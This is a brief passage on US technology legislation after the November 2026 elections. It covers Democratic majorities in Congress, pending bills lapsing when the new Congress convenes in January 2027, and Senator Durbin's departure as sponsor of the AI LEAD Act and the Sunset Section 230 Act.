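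Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate technology companies. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and a member will have to reintroduce it. Durbin, a lead sponsor of both the AI LEAD Act and the Sunset Section 230 Act, didn't seek re-election, so someone else will have to take over his role.
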